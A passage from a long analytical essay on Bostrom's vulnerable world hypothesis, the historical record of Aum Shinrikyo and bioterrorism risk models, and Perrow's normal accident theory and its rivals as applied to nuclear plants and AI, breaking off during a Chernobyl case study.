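Bostrom's threshold for devastation is high. He notes that the death of 15 per cent of the world's people would be, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis could be true without civilisation being doomed, because devastation follows only if research continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists. A period of vulnerability can also end, for example when somebody develops an affordable defence. People who cite "easy nukes" as proof that containment must fail are therefore claiming more than Bostrom does.

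The scenario illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could in a year make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

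Bostrom's other types of vulnerability don't depend on weapons becoming easy to make. Two superpowers might each gain so much from striking first that war becomes likely (Type-2a), or billions of people might each do a little profitable damage, as in a much worse version of global warming (Type-2b). A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresaw. Bostrom sees a hint of one in the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Nine years earlier, other scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

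The argument that cheap weapons will end in catastrophe needs four premises:

1. A sufficiently easy and destructive technology exists to be found, and research will find it.
2. Nobody can take it out of circulation afterwards.
3. Some of the people able to use it will do so at any cost to themselves.
4. No adequate defence arrives in time.

### Whether there is such a technology to find

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He says if the urn holds a black ball, continued research will eventually draw it. That doesn't quite follow, since there may be more possible inventions than anyone will ever make, and an early invention can make a later one harmless.

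The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the possibility seriously without claiming to know the answer. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. He sees a continuum of positions between the two.

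Nielsen's best argument that the world isn't obviously friendly is an imaginary planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a large fire and would think the idea absurd. But with some oxygen and an intense spark they could ignite the sand, and the heat would break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen to feed the fire. They would be in danger only once they understood the chemistry. Nielsen also recalls Admiral William Leahy, who knew a good deal of physics and chemistry and was sure, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

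Nuclear weapons are hard to get for reasons other than the cost of energy. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion costs around $50,000, and that an American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 money, including development. Nielsen also argues that we can't infer that catastrophe is hard to cause from the fact that it hasn't happened by chance. Chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a designer who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. This argument does not supply an example of an easy doomsday weapon, and nobody has a good way of estimating how likely one is.

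In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that many people in the technology industry were saying that guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but that he had not yet seen a data series showing this for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had compared weapons on an index of lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that someone who steals a weapon does not pay what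 it cost to build.

Kelly's claim is partly true, though it sounds too strong. In 2003 one man killed 192 people in Daegu, South Korea, by setting fire to an underground train, and an arsonist in a crowded theatre two centuries ago might have killed about as many.

Hanson's objection works well against the claim that mass destruction is already becoming easier. It is weaker against Bostrom, who did not claim this and whose scenario involves a sudden jump. For example, a chart of how deadly explosives were up to 1944 would not have shown that a weapon like the Hiroshima bomb was coming.

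### Whether anyone can take an invention back

Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." That is roughly true of ideas, but using an idea also takes materials, equipment and skill, and governments can restrict some of those. He recognises this when he proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a machine for making it. In his "easy nukes" scenario, he assumes that such restrictions are impossible.

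People can also influence when technologies arrive. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage work on separating uranium isotopes by laser, because anything that makes enrichment cheaper or easier to hide makes it easier for more states to get nuclear weapons, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. Even if every possible technology is eventually developed, people may still be able to ensure that a vaccine is ready before the pathogen it protects against.

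### Aum Shinrikyo and the will to destroy

Bostrom defends the premise about motives with the law of large numbers. Any given person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain people who do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to do so whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data for the one-in-a-million estimate.

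The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest evidence that such people exist. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. By the mid-1990s the sect had roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by common estimates, and graduates of good universities on its staff. It set out to make biological and chemical weapons.

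Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1995 members repeatedly released what they took to be botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have developed botulism or anthrax as a result. Scientists later identified the anthrax as a strain used in animal vaccines. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the sect's difficulties with both biological and chemical weapons. Their research drew on long interviews with important members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thought practical skill made much of the difference between the two. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas suitably trained people could make a chemical weapon by following instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical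 Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

With the nerve agent sarin the sect did kill. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three releases:

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1994 | The leader of a rival religious group | The sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators |
| 27 June 1994 | The town of Matsumoto | Seven dead |
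| 20 March 1995 | The Tokyo underground | 13 dead, more than 5,500 injured |

Since Zanders wrote in the late 1990s, at least one more victim of each of the two fatal attacks has died from its effects.

Aum shows that a rich, organised group of educated people can want mass death and try for years to cause it, but it was far from able to kill on the scale it wanted. In 2004, terrorists without Aum's money or scientists used ordinary explosives to kill about 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid, many times the number Aum killed in Tokyo.

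The sect's motives also fit Bostrom's definition less well than one would expect from its sermons. In Matsumoto, members targeted judges hearing a land dispute against the sect, and in Tokyo they hoped to disrupt an expected police raid. Both attacks were murderous, but their purposes were limited and the members expected to survive. It is much less certain that they would have released something that might kill everyone, including themselves.

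The attacks led several prominent Americans to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No such attack came. A database described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* listed 107 bioterrorist incidents by 2017, so people have attempted bioterrorism, or at least planned it.

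Writers disagree about why these efforts have achieved so little. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the record mostly to the limits of technology and holds that large numbers of people would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If so, the record offers little reassurance about future technology. The article *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, by contrast, lists among its "myths" the idea that amateur biology could supply terrorists with the knowledge and tools they need. Aum's experience fits both views, because its members lacked skill. Researchers have begun giving novices help from AI to test whether new technology can supply that skill.

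### Who is likeliest to cause a biological disaster

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson (2020) tried to work out whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater danger. They treat a biological attack as a chain of steps from intent to release, each of which the attacker has to complete. The chance of completing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

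The chances of success at each step multiply, so the overall chance falls much faster for weaker actors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 10 per cent chance at each step and a state programme has 90 per cent, and that 10,000 amateurs try for every state that does.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among 10,000 amateurs | Expected successes for one state programme |
|---|---|---|
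| 6 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.81 |

The state is about 50 times likelier to be the culprit when there are six steps, but when there are only two, the culprit is almost certainly an amateur. In the full model in *Who Should We Fear More*, the expected perpetrator of a disaster is also powerful, but weak actors quickly become likelier culprits than strong ones as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits people most.

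In Bostrom's argument, therefore, the number of people with bad intentions is a poor guide to the risk until we know how many difficult steps remain. He estimates that halving that number might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would need. Suppose there are 100,000 potential attackers and the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Halving the 100,000 then removes only about 6 percentage points of risk, while a thousandfold cut removes 60. No campaign against hatred could reduce the number of attackers that much, but keeping one step difficult might.

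Michael Montague, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins, believes that there is such a step. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that a global biological catastrophe requires an agent that spreads by itself and is new to the defenders. How a new organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, including human immune systems and behaviour, so nobody can calculate it from the genome. The designers would have to test the organism under realistic conditions, which he estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. In his view, only a well-funded group that intended harm could do this, and such a group would be large enough for intelligence agencies to notice.

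Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they say nearly the opposite for long chains, so the disagreement is smaller than he suggests. His multiplier is also a judgement, since he says that empirical data are lacking. An attacker who doesn't care about the result could also skip the testing. Montague replies that an untested agent will probably either fail to spread or not be very new. That is plausible for one attempt, but less reassuring if thousands of people can each try.

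If strong actors are the main danger, past state programmes matter more than garage laboratories. The Soviet Union developed biological agents with enhanced virulence and resistance to treatment. But in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to build a weapon that threatened humanity's existence.

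### Whether a defence would come too late

Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear explosions, and that a new vulnerability could appear with very little warning. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction, which might leave hours or days to respond.

That would be too fast for any legislature, but the two halves of his Type-1 category differ in how much warning governments would get. Destroying civilisation with bombs that each destroy a city takes hundreds of separate attacks. Governments would change their behaviour after the first few, and Bostrom expects strong public support for extreme measures once some great cities lay in ruins. A pathogen that kills billions from one release would leave them no chance to adapt. But its makers would have to overcome the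 difficulties that defeated Aum and that Montague describes, and a slower or partial outbreak would give doctors time for quarantine and vaccines. The argument for despair therefore holds only if a weapon can be as simple as the glass-and-battery bomb and as destructive as the pathogen.

### Surveillance and global governance as remedies

Bostrom expects little from halting research or improving human nature, so he turns to the two kinds of governance that the semi-anarchic condition lacks. To stop individuals, states would need to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that this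 would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Monitoring citizens would not stop states that have reasons to attack each other, and if even one country refused to monitor its people, someone there could kill billions. Bostrom therefore adds to surveillance a system of global governance strong enough to compel states, which he notes one dominant superpower could in theory impose.

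Bostrom acknowledges that these remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority stamp out unusual ways of living, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never let anyone try an alternative. He says little about these costs because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether the remedies would be worth having overall. He suggests that states might build the system and leave it mostly switched off, or require several independent parties to consent before anyone could use it. But he admits that building a system capable of "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

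Hanson objected that if a scholar looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government, somebody should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He also cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" and doubted that anyone can weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that favour more government against equally extreme ones that favour less.

Small yearly risks accumulate for the remedy too, which supports his view. If a worldwide surveillance system had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling to a tyrant, the chance of that happening within a century would be 39 per cent. Anyone who thinks a small yearly risk of catastrophe is intolerable has to count this risk as well.

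The system would also make mistakes. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would be dangerous. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom supposes that a frightened public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter, but to stay within that limit the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. If it caught 99.9 per cent of the plotters, eight would remain at large. Civilisation could survive if all eight had city-destroying bombs, but not if even one had the worst imaginable pathogen.

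In practice, Bostrom would start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key equipment, and stricter rules on who may buy biotechnology supplies. These measures don't require surveillance tags and would do little harm if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. He warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last.

The full Panopticon would need vast monitoring offices staffed day and night, software to judge the movements of billions of people, and more software and officials to watch the officers. It would be among the most complicated organisations ever run, and it would have to catch every attempt to use the deadliest weapons.

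## Theories of accidents in complex organisations

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether very complicated organisations, of which Bostrom's surveillance system would be an extreme example, can avoid serious accidents. Charles Perrow, who taught at Yale, held that serious accidents are unavoidable in certain kinds of system, however hard everybody tries. Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that run dangerous equipment for years and rarely have a disaster. Both schools studied accidents and loss of control, and said little about whether a technology spreads or about people who use it to do harm.

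### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the second reactor on Three Mile Island. The reactor had two water circuits. Water in the first flowed through the core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators, where it boiled the water in the second circuit. The steam drove a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, four faults combined within 13 seconds, according to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's account for students at Ohio University.

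1. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should, but a core goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops.
2. Two emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked both of their pipes. Maintenance workers had left the valves closed two days earlier, and the plant's licence forbade running it in that state.
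3. A relief valve opened to lower the rising pressure in the first circuit and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

An operator confirmed that the emergency pumps were running. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights indicating that the valves were closed, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The staff discovered the closed valves after eight minutes, but by then the leak was the greater danger.

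The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed how much water was in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank on the primary cooling circuit that normally holds water below and steam above. That level was high because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill up, since without a cushion of steam a pressure shock could burst a pipe. They therefore cut back the emergency water to a reactor that was already short of it. The alarms were little help. A shift supervisor later testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 lit, even on ordinary days.

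The leak went on for more than two hours, until somebody who had just arrived worked out what was happening. About half the core melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel rods exploded inside the concrete building around the reactor, producing roughly half the pressure the building could withstand. The building held, and according to the NRC, the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. Physical containment had mostly worked even though the operators had lost control of the reactor.

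Other investigators blamed the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency water on, but wrote that this did not "speak to the fundamental causes". Perrow went further and argued that nobody in the control room could reasonably have understood the situation in time.

### Complexity and coupling

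In *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), the second edition of a book from 1984, Perrow traces such accidents to two properties of a system.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan, or that the operators cannot see or understand at the time. Perrow gives the example of a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, leaked past a shaft into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. Complexity in this sense doesn't depend on the number of parts or on how advanced they are. Perrow considered fighter plane production linear, meaning that its steps follow one another in an expected order, and a university complex.

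Tight coupling means that processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. The two properties give a grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so everyone understands what is happening when it breaks, but nobody can stop it. A university is complex and full of surprises, but it is loosely coupled, so someone can take an absent lecturer's class. Perrow classed chemical plants, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering with nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled. He placed all these systems by judgement, without measuring either property.

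A normal accident, or system accident, happens when several failures interact unexpectedly and defeat the safeguards. Perrow separates it from the much more common accident in which a component simply fails, which he thinks people can prevent. He argues that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have a system accident if it runs long enough. He adds that "normal" is "not a statement of frequency", since dying is also normal although each of us does it only once.

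Failure given unlimited time, the weakest of the three meanings of "eventually", is certain only if the hazard does not fall fast enough. Perrow describes hazards that fell in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, where he writes that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so. The jet engine is simpler than the piston engine, and air traffic controllers gained slack once they could keep aircraft in separate lanes. His claim that accidents are inevitable therefore applies to a particular design, and a technology whose designs keep improving could escape it. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* also objects to his wording because complexity and coupling do not start an accident without a trigger. Better parts and training can therefore make accidents rarer even in a bad design.

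A system accident also need not become a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 releases at plants in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became a comparable disaster, because the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby was different. Perrow, the best-known pessimist in the field, concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe. But 17 releases are a small sample. By the same calculation as for nuclear scares, they are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 16 per cent per release.

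### Why more safeguards may not help

Engineers usually guard against the failure of a part by adding a second one. Suppose a pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If two pumps fail independently, both fail together once in a million times. But if something disables both once in every 10,000 times, they fail together about 100 times as often as the engineers estimated, and a third pump will hardly help. Something like this happened at Three Mile Island, where one round of maintenance left both emergency pipes closed.

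Safeguards can also cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island was also a new safety device.

Perrow's account of a false missile alert in June 1980 is more mixed, because one safeguard caused the alert and others ended it. The air defence command NORAD continually sent test messages to its command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with the number of attacking missiles set at zero. A faulty chip worth 46 cents changed the zero to a two, and then to other numbers. NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending, just as the operators at Three Mile Island had no light showing the valve's actual position. Bomber crews started their engines. Within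 three minutes, however, officers knew that the alarm was false, because the satellites and radars, which did not depend on the chip, had detected no launch. Redundancy works when the backup is truly separate, and Perrow is pessimistic because it often turns out not to be.

Reorganising the staff does not easily solve the problem either. A tightly coupled system needs people at the top to give orders, because there is no time for discussion and only they can see the whole system. In a complex system, local staff need freedom to act, because only they can understand an unusual combination of small faults. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local freedom. Perrow wrote of his attempts to solve this that "we could not find a way to have both". He also warned that the fear of accidents might push societies towards highly centralised, authoritarian organisations, which would solve at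 most half of the problem. Bostrom's worldwide monitoring system would face the same difficulty.

Perrow therefore recommended that societies abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and looser.

### Perrow's own limit on the theory

People often credit Perrow with predicting Chernobyl and Bhopal. A reviewer for MIT Technology Review wrote in *Normal Accidents* (2000) that both disasters, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had borne out his warnings perfectly. Perrow, who reviewed the four accidents in the afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, disagreed. He says in *Accidents, Normal* that "none of these were truly system accidents". He wrote that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and that all four accidents were clearly avoidable.

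Arguments about containment that use Chernobyl or Bhopal to show that complex technology must fail rely on cases that the theory excludes. The two disasters are evidence that companies and governments often run dangerous plants badly. That problem may be just as serious, but the remedy is different, because better management would have prevented both disasters.

It is unclear whether Three Mile Island was even a pure system accident, which Perrow describes as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. The plant was running in breach of its licence, and three of the four failures had happened before. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. No harm resulted, because the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in about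 twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Perrow accepted that the managers at Three Mile Island had not tried very hard, but he believed that an accident was inevitable even if they had. That claim cannot be proved from a single plant that was badly run.

### High-reliability organisations

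The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began with organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. With colleagues, they observed several kinds of work, including flight operations on American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, jets take off and land at short intervals on a small deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and a large part of the young crew is new each year. They found that even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing if he saw something wrong. In air traffic control, rank mattered on quiet days, but when traffic was heavy, colleagues gathered around a controller to watch for conflicts and offer advice, and authority shifted to whoever had the most skill.

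Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, lists five habits that later researchers drew from this work, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018):

- Staff study every near miss, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They hire people with different training so that an odd event gets more than one explanation.
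- A small group constantly compares what the system is doing with what it ought to do.
- Teams practise improvising.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and decisions go to the people with the relevant expertise.

These habits suggest that an organisation can resolve Perrow's dilemma by centralising its goals and training so thoroughly that it can safely leave decisions to the people on the spot. Davis-Besse supports this school, since a company with the first habit would have passed on the warning.

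### Sagan and the nuclear near misses

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories against the record of the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces seemed likely to support the Berkeley school's theory because they had money and strict discipline, their leaders dreaded an accident, and no weapon had ever gone off by mistake. Sagan looked for accidents and near misses and asked which theory explained them better.

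On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear. He set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. They were about to do so when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

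Perrow reports in *Accidents, Normal* that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, units often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. The interests of particular groups and "macho" values took priority over safety. Perrow is not a neutral source, but the failure to learn contradicts the Berkeley school's central claim, and it occurred in an organisation with strong reasons to learn.

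The near misses can't settle which theory is right overall, because nobody knows what share of nuclear scares would end in disaster. A follower of Perrow can point to the absurd link between a fence in Minnesota and a runway in Wisconsin, while a follower of La Porte can point to the officer in the car.

### Leveson's criticism of both schools

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both schools went wrong. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), she and her co-authors accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but reject his pessimism. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which is among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that need not touch, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. Such measures often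 make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the damage, since lifeboats save people whatever sank the ship. This is a good reply to the claim that safety measures always add complexity, but it helps less with a technology that is dangerous because of what makes it useful. In such cases people have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals, and Leveson and her colleagues say that engineers can inform that decision but cannot settle it.

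Dulac and colleagues are more critical of the Berkeley school. Roberts had suggested that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They reply that almost any organisation still in business would meet that standard. The objection is fair. Airlines make roughly 35 million flights a year, so a crash rate of one flight in 50,000 could meet Roberts's standard and still mean about 700 crashes a year.

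They also argue that the Berkeley researchers picked easy cases. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather, and landing aircraft safely is the main purpose of the exercise. NASA, by contrast, was under pressure to launch the space shuttle, and at one time over 3,000 of the shuttle's more than 4,000 most critical components were flying on waivers, which allowed flights before engineers had completely resolved a potential problem.

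Perrow's chart partly supports them, because it places airways and power grids, both of which the Berkeley school studied, among the linear systems. But he classed both as tightly coupled, while Leveson and her colleagues call air traffic control loosely coupled. If experts can disagree about one of the two properties in the same system, it is hard to say in advance which systems the theory covers. According to Dietterich, the Berkeley school also studied nuclear power plants, which anyone would place in the dangerous corner.

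### Whether anything could prove Perrow wrong

Critics complain that normal accident theory is unfalsifiable. Perrow does not say how often accidents should happen or by when. An accident at a nuclear plant confirms the theory, but 40 years without one does not refute it, because an accident could still happen later.

The year 2000 computer problem illustrates this. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and many people feared that failures would cascade around the world at midnight. According to Princeton University Press's description of the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow considered the problem the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow gave some of the credit to repairs made beforehand, and otherwise concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He was quite possibly right,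 but if we judge how tightly coupled a system is by whether an accident happened, we can't also use coupling to predict that accident.

A comparative version of Perrow's theory can be tested. If complexity and coupling are dangerous, plants with more of both should have more accidents. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker found a way to measure the two properties in oil refineries, and Perrow reports that their results support the theory. Such a finding would help a regulator decide which refineries to inspect first, but not predict when a particular refinery will have an accident.

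*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by considering time. They use the familiar picture of each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes that move. Given enough time, the holes line up and an accident happens, but they wrote that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if this takes far longer than anyone intends to run the system.

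In their view, an organisation can start out as reliable as the Berkeley school says and then decline. A good record makes people complacent, and they drop procedures that seem to waste time. Scott Snook, who taught at West Point, named this "practical drift" after studying how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, in clear weather, after about three years of safe daily flights. Each unit had adapted the rules sensibly to its own work, but the units no longer worked properly together. If Snook is right, a long record without accidents can be a sign of low risk but can also increase the risk, so experience alone may not keep making a technology safer.

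### Applying the theories to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI meets all the conditions of Perrow's theory. Many AI systems are opaque even to their makers. They act faster than people can intervene, particularly in financial markets, cyberspace and war. Their operators have goals besides safety, and competition makes them hurry. Maas thought that many applications might be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He also feared that operators would not recognise near misses and would therefore lose the Berkeley school's best source of lessons. He made an exception for uses where slow human institutions act on the output, such as sentencing, because people there have time to notice errors. His suggestions, which he called "largely speculative", include slower systems, looser connections, varied designs and shared incident reports.

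Dietterich took the Berkeley side and treated reliability as a property of the people and the software together. He wanted AI systems to watch for anomalies, including signs of overconfidence in the human team, and to have the power to halt operations. He also proposed that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. When police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events, it correctly identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. That many false alarms is tolerable if officers have time to check each one. Dietterich opposed putting the same software in body cameras because a lone officer facing someone who may be armed would not have that time. His rule is the most usable idea in this group of papers because an official can apply it without knowing the odds of an accident.

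In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's grid of complexity and coupling. They judged the AI of the time complex but not tightly coupled, since few systems joined several models together, and expected future AI to be both, the dangerous combination in Perrow's theory. They added that AI is easily available, so failures can begin anywhere, and incomplete, in that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. They concluded that a normal accident is "only a matter of time". They also wrote that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow denied this.

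Their placement was reasonable for 2022. Companies have since connected language models to browsers, payment systems and one another, moving towards the tighter coupling they expected. Their case for complexity is weaker. They cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but Perrow did not define complexity by the number of parts. A single model that nobody understands may be unreliable without being part of a complex system in his sense, if a person reads its answers before acting. Several of their examples look like component failures. In one, Facebook's software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them", and the police trusted the translation and arrested the man who had posted it. Better software or a second translator would have prevented the arrest.

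These theories bear on the argument about cheap technology because wide availability changes who operates it. Perrow wrote about plants that cost billions and have trained crews. If millions of people run AI systems, very few of those systems will have anything like an aircraft carrier's crew, and the habits that the Berkeley school admired will be rare. But most of the systems will control nothing that could cause a disaster. The danger depends on how many are both powerful and carelessly operated, and none of these papers estimates that number.

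Maas, Dietterich, and Bianchi and colleagues also leave the theories untested on AI. They assign properties to AI by argument and example, as Perrow did with his grid. None of them measured coupling or complexity in a set of AI systems and checked whether the systems with more of both failed more often. Williams and Yampolskiy examined the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found malicious intent in only eight. But such a database leaves out the systems that ran without trouble, so it cannot give a failure rate for any kind of system.

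## Case studies of Chernobyl and Bhopal

Perrow thought the people responsible could have avoided both Chernobyl and Bhopal, and the records are detailed enough to check this. In each case the organisation in charge blamed its own workers, and investigators later found defects that engineers, managers or officials had known about before the accident.

### The test at Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet type of reactor in which cooling water flows upwards through tubes in a block of graphite seven metres high. Operators control the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it turns to steam the reaction can speed up, which makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. The coefficient was strongly positive in a core with partly used fuel and few rods inserted, although the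 RBMK's design documents gave it as negative.

The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of a safety feature. A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it shuts down. The designers wanted the turbine to power the pumps briefly as it slowed down if the plant lost its power supply. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of this feature. Engineers had tried it at unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine didn't supply suitable current for long enough. Further trials followed in 1984 and 1985.

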